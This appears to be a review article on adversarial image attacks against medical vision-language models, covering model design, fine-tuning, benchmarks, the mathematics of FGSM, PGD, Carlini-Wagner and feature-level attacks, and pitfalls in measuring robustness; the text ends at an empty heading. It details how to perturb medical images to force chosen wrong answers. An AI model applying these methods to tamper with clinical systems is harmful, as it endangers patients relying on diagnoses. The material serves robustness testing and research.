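# Adversarial robustness of fine-tuned vision-language models in medical question answering

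## Medical vision-language models and adversarial images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text. In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), the image might be an X-ray, a scan or a tissue slide, and the text is a question about it, often with a list of answers to choose from. Some of these models answer most test questions correctly on ordinary images but fail on adversarial images, in which an attacker has made very small, calculated changes to cause the model to answer incorrectly.

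In *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a medical VLM a lung X-ray and asked, "What type of image is this?" The model answered "X-ray". They then shifted the brightness of the pixels by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, and asked again. The model answered "MRI", a wrong answer they had chosen in advance. The question takes almost no medical knowledge, so a hard diagnosis can't explain the error. Across all the X-ray questions in their test, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 16.7%.

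### How a medical VLM answers a question

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) describes the usual three-part design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model produces the answer.

Suppose the X-ray question comes with four options: A for MRI, B for CT, C for X-ray and D for ultrasound. The model is MedGemma 4B, an open medical VLM with about 4 billion parameters, which Google Research and Google DeepMind describe in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Software first resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels, which is about 2.4 million numbers at three colour values per pixel. A 400-million-parameter vision encoder called SigLIP processes these numbers, and the language model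 receives 256 image tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). A token is the unit a language model works on; in text, it is a word or part of one. The language model uses the image tokens, the question and the options to compute a probability for every possible next token, and outputs "C".

The language model receives information about the image only through those 256 tokens. An attacker who can make them more like the tokens an MRI scan would produce can change the answer without altering the question or the language model.

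Vision-language models differ in how they connect the image encoder to the language model. In Qwen3-VL, a family of general-purpose open models, a two-layer network merges each 2-by-2 block of image features into one token, and the number of tokens depends on the size of the image. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model.

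*OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored each model in two ways. The first matched the model's free answer to the most similar option, and the second took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. It needed both because some medical models did not answer with any of the options offered. A low score can therefore come from trouble with the answer format as well as with the image.

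### How a general model becomes a medical one

Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM from Microsoft, by training the general model LLaVA in two stages, which together took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors. The first stage used 600,000 captioned figures from biomedical papers and updated only the projector. The second stage was instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and good responses. It used 60,000 images with conversations that GPT-4 had written from the captions, without access to the images, and updated the projector and the language model. Neither stage changed the vision encoder. Banerjee and Saifuddin point out that many training pipelines freeze the encoder in this way, which may leave it with no defence against adversarial images.

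MedGemma's developers retrained the SigLIP image encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. About 32.6 million of these used small patches of tissue slides, and only 635,000 used other kinds of medical image. The developers mixed the medical pairs into SigLIP's original training data at a weight of 2%, then trained the language model to work with the altered encoder. For version 1.5, they froze that encoder and further trained only the language model (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

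A developer can also fine-tune a model on a particular set of questions and answers. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix W with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, LoRA trains a matrix B (2,560 by r) and a matrix A (r by 2,560), and the model uses W + BA. With r set to 8, LoRA trains 40,960 numbers instead of about 6.6 million.

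Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same question, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average of its group. The paper says the score comes from a separate model that grades the written reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right. MedGemma's developers used reinforcement learning for all their post-training with images because they found it generalized better than supervised fine-tuning.

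### Medical training and training for the test

A "medically fine-tuned" model may have learned from medical images in general or from the training portion of the benchmark that supplies the test questions. In the second case, it has also learned the benchmark's phrasing, image sources and common answers. Li and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the two. The table gives accuracy (%) on closed questions, mostly yes/no, from three datasets.

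| Dataset | LLaVA, zero-shot | LLaVA-Med, zero-shot | LLaVA, fine-tuned on the dataset | LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 59.2 | 61.4 | 65.1 | 84.2 |
| SLAKE | 50.2 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 85.3 |
| PathVQA | 45.7 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 91.2 |

In the zero-shot setting, where the model had no fine-tuning on the dataset, medical training added only about 2 points on VQA-RAD, or six questions out of 272, and accuracy was still not far above chance. Fine-tuning on the dataset then added another 23 points. The general model gained only 6 points from the same kind of fine-tuning, so the high scores seem to require both medical training and fine-tuning on the dataset.

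A model can be familiar with some benchmarks and not others. MedGemma's training data included SLAKE and VQA-RAD, but its developers removed PathVQA over doubts about its quality and used nothing from MedXpertQA. MedGemma's scores on SLAKE therefore reflect performance on a familiar benchmark, unlike its scores on MedXpertQA. Papers' labels don't always make a model's training clear. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* has "zero-shot" in its subtitle, but the researchers fine-tuned MedGemma on the study's own training set.

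Pramana and colleagues report that standard fine-tuned models fall from 95% accuracy to about 25% under attack. Their training and test questions came from the same benchmark. The drop could reflect the medical content, familiarity with the benchmark, or a high starting accuracy that left more room to fall, which complicates any claim that medical fine-tuning makes a model fragile.

### The question sets

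The experiments use six datasets. Hu and colleagues built OmniMedVQA. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced *MedXpertQA*, the hardest of the six, and *ReXVQA* (2025) is the one devoted to chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Contents | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 3,515 questions on 315 radiology images of the head, chest and abdomen | About half yes/no, the rest a word or short phrase |
| SLAKE | 14,028 questions in English and Chinese on 642 radiology images | Closed and open; about 40% of the English questions are closed |
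| PathVQA | 32,799 questions on 4,998 pathology images | About half closed, half open |
| OmniMedVQA | 127,995 questions on 118,010 images of 12 types | Two to four options |
| MedXpertQA (image part) | 2,000 test questions from professional exams and similar sources, with patient details | Five options |
| ReXVQA | A large set of questions on chest X-rays | Lettered options, at least four |

Random guessing would score 50% on yes/no questions, between 25% and 50% on OmniMedVQA, and 20% on the image part of MedXpertQA, because the number of answer options differs. On the image part of MedXpertQA, MedGemma 1.5 4B scores 26.4%, compared with 74.4% for Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro. MedGemma's score is only 6.4 points above guessing, so an attack can remove little accuracy above chance.

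High scores call for some caution too. To make OmniMedVQA, Hu and colleagues used templates to turn 73 image classification datasets into questions, then had GPT-3.5 reword the questions and write the wrong options. Zuo and colleagues warn that rigid templates, such as those in SLAKE, let a model score well through shortcuts tied to the template. The rewording may reduce that problem in OmniMedVQA, but the task is still to choose among the labels of a known dataset.

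### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. If x is the original image and δ is the change, the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits the size of δ. It usually caps the change to each colour value of each pixel, so ε = 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to four brightness levels. Other budgets limit the total size of the change across the image.

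To interpret a perturbation budget, readers need to know the scale of the pixel values. A change of four levels in an 8-bit image equals 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 8/255 in MedGemma's software, which converts pixel values to a range from −1 to 1.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Chang and colleagues also describe a gray-box attacker, who might know the model family and practise on a similar model. Their X-ray attack was white-box. White-box access is easy to get for open models such as MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, since anyone can download the weights, although altering an image inside a hospital is a separate difficulty.

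Medical images also pick up unintended changes, called corruptions, such as noise, blur and compression marks. A corruption can be as large as an adversarial perturbation, or much larger, and do less harm. This is because its changes to the pixels push the answer in different directions and largely cancel out, while the millions of tiny changes in an adversarial perturbation all push the same way. Alongside each attack, Banerjee and Saifuddin tested random noise with the same limit on the change to each pixel. Without such a control, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the model copes badly with any disturbance.

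### From image classifiers to VLMs

Concern about adversarial attacks on medical machine learning predates medical VLMs. Finlayson and colleagues brought it to a wide scientific readership in a 2019 *Science* article about classifiers, models that assign an image one label from a fixed list, such as benign or malignant.

In *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*, Thota, Veerla and colleagues (2024) moved from attacking classifiers to attacking PLIP, a pathology model that handles both images and text. PLIP was trained on 208,414 image-text pairs from medical Twitter and other public sources, according to *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*. It measures how well an image matches each of several captions rather than writing answers, so a user can classify tissue by offering one caption per tissue type.

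The test images were 7,180 patches from 50 patients with colorectal cancer, covering nine tissue types. The team used projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up a perturbation in many small steps, and targeted a particular wrong label for each image. After 10 steps, the attack success rate (here, the share of images classified with the attacker's chosen label) was 100% for every tissue type.

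That result is strong, but it covers a narrower task than medical VQA because PLIP has no language model to read a question and compose an answer. The size of the perturbation is also unclear, since Thota and colleagues give ε = 0.3 without a scale or a type of budget. If this were a per-pixel cap on a range from 0 to 1, it would allow shifts of 76 brightness levels, which would be easy to see. But their altered images score 0.94 to 0.99 on a similarity index where 1 means identical, so 0.3 probably means something else. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, a later paper, goes further with a single trained noise pattern that an attacker can add to many different images.

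Image-only classifiers also remain vulnerable. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tested DenseNet121, a standard network for chest X-rays, on distinguishing COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. A one-step attack with ε = 0.021, about five brightness levels, cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. Normal X-rays fared worst, with accuracy falling from 78% to 42%, and the network labelled 24 of the 50 as non-COVID pneumonia. Blurring the attacked images lowered overall accuracy further, to 34.7%, about what guessing among three labels would give. But Gabriel and Yusuf report no result for blurred clean images, so the blur itself may have caused much of that drop.

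Gabriel and Yusuf fine-tuned on only 600 of the dataset's 85,318 images and tested on just 150, so the 95% interval for the attacked accuracy is roughly 54% to 70%. They also suggest that everyday artefacts may already endanger clinical systems, because scanner differences and JPEG compression change pixels by about as much as the attack does. Their data don't support this, because those artefacts are corruptions, not adversarial perturbations, and the audit didn't test random noise of the same size.

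## How gradient-based attacks are computed

To compute an adversarial perturbation, an attacker needs a measure of the model's error on a question and a way to find pixel changes that increase it. This measure is usually the loss, which developers try to reduce during training.

### From the answer back to the pixels

Call the image x, the question q and the tokens of the correct answer y₁ to yₙ. The cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to those tokens:

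L(x, q, y) = −log p(y₁ | x, q) − log p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the correct answer to the X-ray question is the single token "C". If the model gives "C" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. Pramana and colleagues fine-tune their medical models by lowering this loss. In the first stage of their adversarial training, an attack changes the image to raise it.

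The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for every colour value of every pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input. If v stands for the vision encoder's features and z for the image tokens that the projector makes from them, then

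∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂v · ∂v/∂x

In MedGemma 4B, backpropagation through the language model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the 256 image tokens. Continuing back through the projector and the encoder gives a gradient with about 2.4 million entries, one for each number in the resized image. The full calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Training uses the same calculation to update the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and updates the image. Freezing the vision encoder during fine-tuning does not prevent this, because freezing only stops weight updates and the gradient still passes through the encoder to the image. The attacker usually keeps the question fixed too, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a study of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision.

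### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, q, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The budget limits only the largest change to any single value, so changing every value by ε stays within it. This largest change is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖∞ and equal to the largest |δᵢ|.

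A linear model shows how such small changes can flip an answer. Suppose the model scores a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results, and a positive score means the right answer. With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens the rest by ε. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0157, or about 1.57, so a score of 1 becomes −0.57 and the answer flips. Changing each pixel by ε in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.0157, a hundredth as much. In general, the attack shifts the score by ε times the average absolute weight times the number of pixels, so the shift grows with the size of the image even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

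Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a large budget of ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for linear classifiers, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more.

For a deep network it is only an approximation, because the gradient describes the loss near the current image. Evidence on its accuracy is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the score of the attacker's chosen class changes almost linearly between a clean image and its adversarial version,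 with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, because a path made of many short linear pieces may still be nearly straight overall. The bends still give an attacker a reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each step is

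xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, q, y)) )

Here k counts the steps and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. That range extends ε above and below the original value, but never beyond black or white. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

In the linear example, with steps of 1/255 from the clean image, each step lowers the score by 0.39. After four steps, the score has fallen by 1.57 and every pixel is at its limit. A fifth step would put each pixel five levels from its original value, so the projection moves it back to four and the score stays the same. PGD therefore lowers the score of a linear model no more than FGSM does.

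In a deep network, the sign of a gradient entry can change as the other pixels change. With ε = 4/255, a pixel with an original brightness of 120 may range from 116 to 124, and a random start might put it at 122.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value before projection | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | + | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | + | 125 | 124 |
| 4 | − | 123 | 123 |

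If the gradient at the clean image was positive, FGSM would have set this pixel to 124 and left it there. PGD can reverse direction at step 4, when darkening the pixel now increases the loss.

PGD also works with an L2 budget, which limits the overall size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). Each step then follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε. An L2 budget lets the attacker make larger changes to the pixels that matter most. It is hard to interpret without the image size, because small changes to many values add up. Changing every value in MedGemma's input by 4/255 has an L2 size of about 24, while turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.

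PGD increases the loss step by step, so it can get stuck at a local maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard datasets of very small pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, so it supports the same claim less strongly for a VLM with billions of parameters.

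With fixed-size steps, a pixel near its best value can keep jumping back and forth across it. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by shrinking the steps over time. Another common choice is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The formulas so far describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss on the right answer and accept any wrong one. A targeted attack picks a wrong answer y* and lowers the loss on it, so the plus sign becomes a minus:

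x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, q, y*))

The attack that made a model call an X-ray an MRI was of this kind.

Making a model give a chosen wrong answer is usually harder than making it give any wrong answer, and one-step attacks are poorly suited to it. Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 photographs on a classifier with 1,000 possible labels. FGSM could always produce some wrong label, but it produced a randomly chosen target label for only 2% of the images. Their own iterative attack produced the target label every time, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.006, or about one and a half brightness levels.

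When a question has few answer options, targeted attacks can also help an attacker who only wants the model to answer wrongly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, notes that lowering confidence in the right answer is not exactly the same as raising it in a wrong one, and recommends trying both. For a question with four options, this requires one untargeted attack and three targeted attacks, one for each wrong answer.

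Untargeted attacks are harder with free-text answers, because raising the loss on the words "X-ray" might only lead the model to write "radiograph", which is still correct. A targeted attack, or a question with lettered options, avoids this problem.

### The smallest change that works: Carlini-Wagner

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and do as much damage as they can within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. It minimizes

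‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest score of any other answer − score of the target answer, −κ)

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the target, option A, has a score of 3 and the correct answer, option C, has a score of 5. Then f is 2, and it falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, f stops falling there. With κ = 3, it keeps falling until A leads by 3, which gives a more confident wrong answer. For an untargeted version, *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, uses the correct answer's score minus the highest other score.

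The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. If it is too small, the attack leaves the answer unchanged, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for a good value in 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimized w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

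"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven attack objectives and uses one based on the model's raw scores instead of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy performed worst, and the best and worst objectives differed in quality by a factor of three. When a model is almost certain, its probabilities barely respond to small pixel changes, so the cross-entropy gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply further away. As a result, no single value of c, the weight on the attack objective relative to the size of the perturbation, suits the whole search.

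A Carlini-Wagner attack that runs twenty rounds of 10,000 steps computes 200,000 gradients for one image, compared with one for FGSM and perhaps 100 for PGD. Pramana and colleagues write out a Carlini-Wagner attack for an image and a medical question, but they tested only PGD, citing limited computing resources.

### Attacking the features or the embeddings

An attacker doesn't have to use the answer at all. Banerjee and Saifuddin ran PGD on a loss that involves only the vision encoder g:

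L_feat(δ) = −(1/P) · Σₚ cos( g(x + δ)ₚ, g(x)ₚ )

The encoder produces a feature vector for each of the image's P patches. The cosine similarity between a patch's clean and altered vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. The loss increases as these similarities fall, so maximizing it makes the altered image's features as different from the originals as the perturbation budget allows. The calculation doesn't require a question or a correct answer, so the same perturbation can be used for any question about the image. It also doesn't run the language model, which is usually the largest part of a VLM.

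The gradient of this loss is zero at the clean image, because the two sets of features are identical there and every cosine is at its maximum. A zero gradient gives FGSM no direction in which to perturb the clean image, and PGD therefore needs a random start.

Disrupting image features can make a model's answers much worse. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack on the encoder alone cut scores by 75.1% on average across several tasks and models. In *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), LLaVA failed to give a reasonable answer even to "What is artificial intelligence?" when the question came with an attacked image. But a feature loss doesn't target a particular answer. The features may change a lot in ways that are irrelevant to the question, and a model that withstands a feature attack may still fail under an attack aimed at its answer.

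The attacker can also skip the encoder and perturb the image tokens z that enter the language model as input embeddings. The loss becomes L(z + η, q, y), where η is the perturbation. This attack takes little compute and is useful for studying the language model separately, but the encoder and projector may not map any image to z + η, so an attacker who can only supply an image might be unable to carry it out.

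The budget is also hard to interpret, because an embedding has no brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues found a related problem when they trained networks against perturbations of hidden layers. The networks learned very large internal values, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect, and the researchers concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. Robustness to a fixed change in the embeddings could likewise result merely from large embedding values.

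### From a calculated perturbation to an image file

A perturbation that works inside the attack software can fail after someone saves and reopens the image, and resizing is one reason. An X-ray file may be several thousand pixels wide, while MedGemma takes images of 896 by 896 pixels. Shrinking the file blends neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. An attacker can account for this by perturbing the original file and including the resizing in the gradient calculation. An experiment that adds the perturbation after resizing tests an easier attack.

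Normalization, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the model, also affects the budget. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, ε = 0.007 was one brightness level on their network's scale, but it would be nearly two on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary image files also store whole brightness levels, so software has to round the result. A PGD perturbation of four levels survives rounding well, but a very small L2 perturbation may not. For example, an L2 perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over MedGemma's input, changes each value by about 0.16 of a level, which rounding would erase. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes. When rounding spoiled an attack, they adjusted single pixels by one level until it worked again, and this repair never failed.

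Rounding also has no useful gradient, because its output is constant between jumps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes a workaround for steps that barely change the image, in which the attack applies the step as usual in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to attack well. If the reference text has 200 tokens of reasoning and one token of answer, the answer supplies only one of the 201 terms in the loss. The attack may mostly make the reference wording less likely, which need not change the conclusion. Computing the loss on the answer alone doesn't fully solve this, because the answer depends on the reasoning, and the model writes new reasoning for each altered image. The gradient can't pass through the model's choice of words, so a perturbation that works with a fixed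 reasoning text may fail when the model writes its own. An attacker can have the model write new reasoning every few steps and average the gradient over several versions, but this takes much more computation. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to the reasoning process.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

A failed attack may have missed a harmful perturbation, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain under the best possible attack. If the attack is poor, that limit is too high.

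*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested a VLM with two vision encoders and perturbed the input to only one of them. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, accuracy was 39.3% on clean images and 39.1% under FGSM, which alone would suggest that the model was robust. With 100 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 12.9%.

Tao and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on two general-purpose VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM. They used TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs, and computed the perturbations on the vision encoders. In half the tests, the prompt also included text that separate software had extracted from the image. The table gives accuracy (%).

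| Model | Prompt | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Question only | 47.3 | 37.2 | 22.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Question and extracted text | 58.5 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| PrismVLM | Question only | 56.9 | 41.3 | 26.1 |
| PrismVLM | Question and extracted text | 61.9 | 49.7 | 31.4 |

PGD removed between two and more than four times as many points as FGSM. The gap was widest for LLaVA-1.5 with the extracted text, where FGSM removed only 4.8 points and PGD removed 21. The team's own attack, which uses shrinking steps, took PrismVLM down to 22.8% on the plain questions, so even PGD did not find the worst case. The team uses "attack success rate" to mean the drop in percentage points, and gives no perturbation budget for this test. The table is good evidence of the attacks' relative strength, but not of how fragile these models are compared with models in other studies.

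Weak attacks can also fail because the model's gradients are poor guides, a problem called gradient masking. Some defences flatten the loss around each image or make the gradient point in an unhelpful direction, but harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a weak form of adversarial training can produce near-perfect results against FGSM in this way, and advises against relying on FGSM alone.

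The simplest remedy is to run more steps. The guide recommends doubling the number and checking whether the attack gets stronger. If it does, the original number was too low. *Chain of Attack* (2024) got its best results with 100 steps, the most it tried, while in *Break the Visual Perception* the gains slowed only after about 800. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) computed attacks on three substitute models. Going from 300 to 600 steps raised the attack's score on the target model Gemma 4 12B from 0.54 to 0.58, so 300 had not been enough. But extra steps don't always help an attack that has to transfer to another model. Tao and colleagues found that the success rate of one such attack on image classifiers fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20.

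Restarting from new random points can matter more than adding steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported 57.4% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained image classifier. With 100 steps and no restarts, accuracy was 57.2%, so the attack appeared to have converged. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images and got 52.9%. The smaller sample could explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. The result also qualifies Mądry and colleagues' finding that different starts lead to similar losses, since even a slightly higher loss is enough to flip an answer that was close to the boundary.

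Any one loss may be flawed, so a careful test might combine cross-entropy, the difference between raw scores, and several targeted attacks. A fair combined result counts the answer to each question as robust only if it survives every attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 steps of APGD as its main test and adds a stronger ensemble of APGD attacks. It uses only 3 steps to generate images for adversarial training, where every step slows training.

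Some results suggest that an attack is faulty. PGD should not do worse than FGSM, and an attack with full access to the weights should not do worse than one that only queries the model or is transferred from another model. Accuracy should also not rise as the budget grows. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports the expected decline for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose accuracy on general questions about photographs falls from 76.4% to 36.3% at ε = 2/255 and to 30.3% at 4/255. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so accuracy above guessing at that budget means the attack is broken. For medical questions, the baseline should be the accuracy of a model that gets no useful image, because the wording of a question can give away part of the answer.

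A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. If the defence filters the image, the attack should compute its gradient through the filter or a smooth approximation of it. If the defence adds random noise, the attack should average its gradient over many noisy copies. Testing with perturbations computed against the undefended model can show only that the defence stops an attacker who is unaware of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls this test "an absolute bare-minimum".

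## How clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are compared

The model answers each question twice, once with the clean image and once with the perturbed image. Papers summarize these pairs of answers in different ways. In the invented test below, the same answers give a loss of 62 points, 69% or 95%, depending on the measure.

### Six measures from one test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and an attacker runs a targeted attack towards one wrong option on every question.

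| Answer on the clean image | Right under attack | Attacker's option | Another wrong option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 270 | 540 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 280 | 610 | 110 | 1,000 |

The attack changes 630 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. A wrong answer can become right by accident when a perturbation weakens the wrong option the model had preferred but doesn't make the attacker's option rank first.

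| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share right on unaltered images | 900/1,000 = 90.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | Share right on perturbed images | 280/1,000 = 28.0% |
| Absolute drop | Clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack | 62.0 points |
| Share retained | Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 28.0/90.0 = 31.1% |
| Attack success rate | Share of initially right answers that become wrong | 630/900 = 70.0% |
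| Targeted success rate | Share of all answers that match the attacker's option | 610/1,000 = 61.0% |

The attack success rate is 70.0%, but the model loses 68.9% of its clean accuracy because the 10 wrong answers that became right under attack offset some of the loss. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use a stricter measure, robust accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The budget includes leaving the image unchanged, so a question the model got wrong before the attack can't count. By this measure, the model scores at most 27.0%.

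The targeted success rate also depends on the denominator. It includes 70 questions that the model had already answered wrongly, perhaps in some cases by choosing the attacker's option. Among only the questions that the model first answered correctly, the rate is 540 out of 900, or 60.0%.

A drop in accuracy reported as a negative number can be either a percentage of clean accuracy or a difference in percentage points. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a fall in LLaVA's accuracy from 87.5% to 52.1% as −41, the percentage of clean accuracy lost. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports an almost identical fall, from 87.4% to 51.4%, as −36.0, in percentage points.

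### Why a high starting score matters

The model above (A) falls from 90% to 28% under attack, and a weaker model (B) falls from 50% to 20% under the same kind of attack. A hospital choosing between them on expected performance under attack would prefer A, because it still answers more questions correctly. B looks more robust when the models are compared by the drop in accuracy (30 points, against 62 for A) or by the share of accuracy retained (40%, against 31% for A).

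An attack can't reduce a model's accuracy by more than its clean accuracy, so a model with higher clean accuracy has more to lose. Suppose a model has 50% accuracy on clean inputs and 20% under attack. If fine-tuning raises its clean accuracy to 90% but leaves its accuracy under attack at 20%, the drop grows from 30 points to 70. A larger drop after medical fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of greater fragility unless accuracy under attack falls too.

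### Chance

On questions with four options, an attack that only destroys the information in the image reduces the model to guessing, so accuracy falls to near 25%. An attack that reliably makes the model choose wrong answers pushes accuracy towards zero.

A model can score near chance because the attack only destroyed information, or because it steered the model to the attacker's option on some questions and failed on others. Model A scores 28% under attack but gives the attacker's option 61% of the time. Random guessing would give that option about 25% of the time, so this attack did steer the model.

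To correct a drop for chance, divide it by the accuracy the model had above chance:

share of above-chance accuracy lost = (clean − attacked) / (clean − chance)

The corrected loss is 62/65, or 95%, for A and 30/25, or 120%, for B. A loss above 100% means the model does worse than guessing under attack. The correction reverses the ranking by absolute drop. However, the corrected loss is unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance. MedGemma 1.5 4B's clean accuracy on MedXpertQA is 6.4 points above chance, so a one-point change in its accuracy under attack would shift the corrected loss by about 16 percentage points.

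Accuracy can fall below chance even if the attack doesn't steer the model toward wrong answers. If an evaluator runs three attacks on four-option questions and counts a question as correct only when the model answers it correctly under all three, a model that guesses independently each time will get credit for an average of 1 question in 64, or 1.6%. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) describes a similar evaluation, which repeats the attack using several reference answers and then uses higher numerical precision to attack the questions the model still gets right. On 500 general images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 4.3% at ε = 2/255, 0.5% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. These figures are good estimates of worst-case accuracy, but they don't show how much a single attempt would lower it.

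A model's habit of giving the same answer whatever the question can have the same effect on clean images. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) paired 118 VQA-RAD questions whose answer was "yes" with altered questions whose answer was "no". Random guessing would get both questions in a pair right 25% of the time, while a model that always says "yes" would score 50% on single questions and zero on pairs. The first version of LLaVA-Med scored 43.2% on single questions and 3.4% on pairs, on unaltered images.

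### Accuracy without the image

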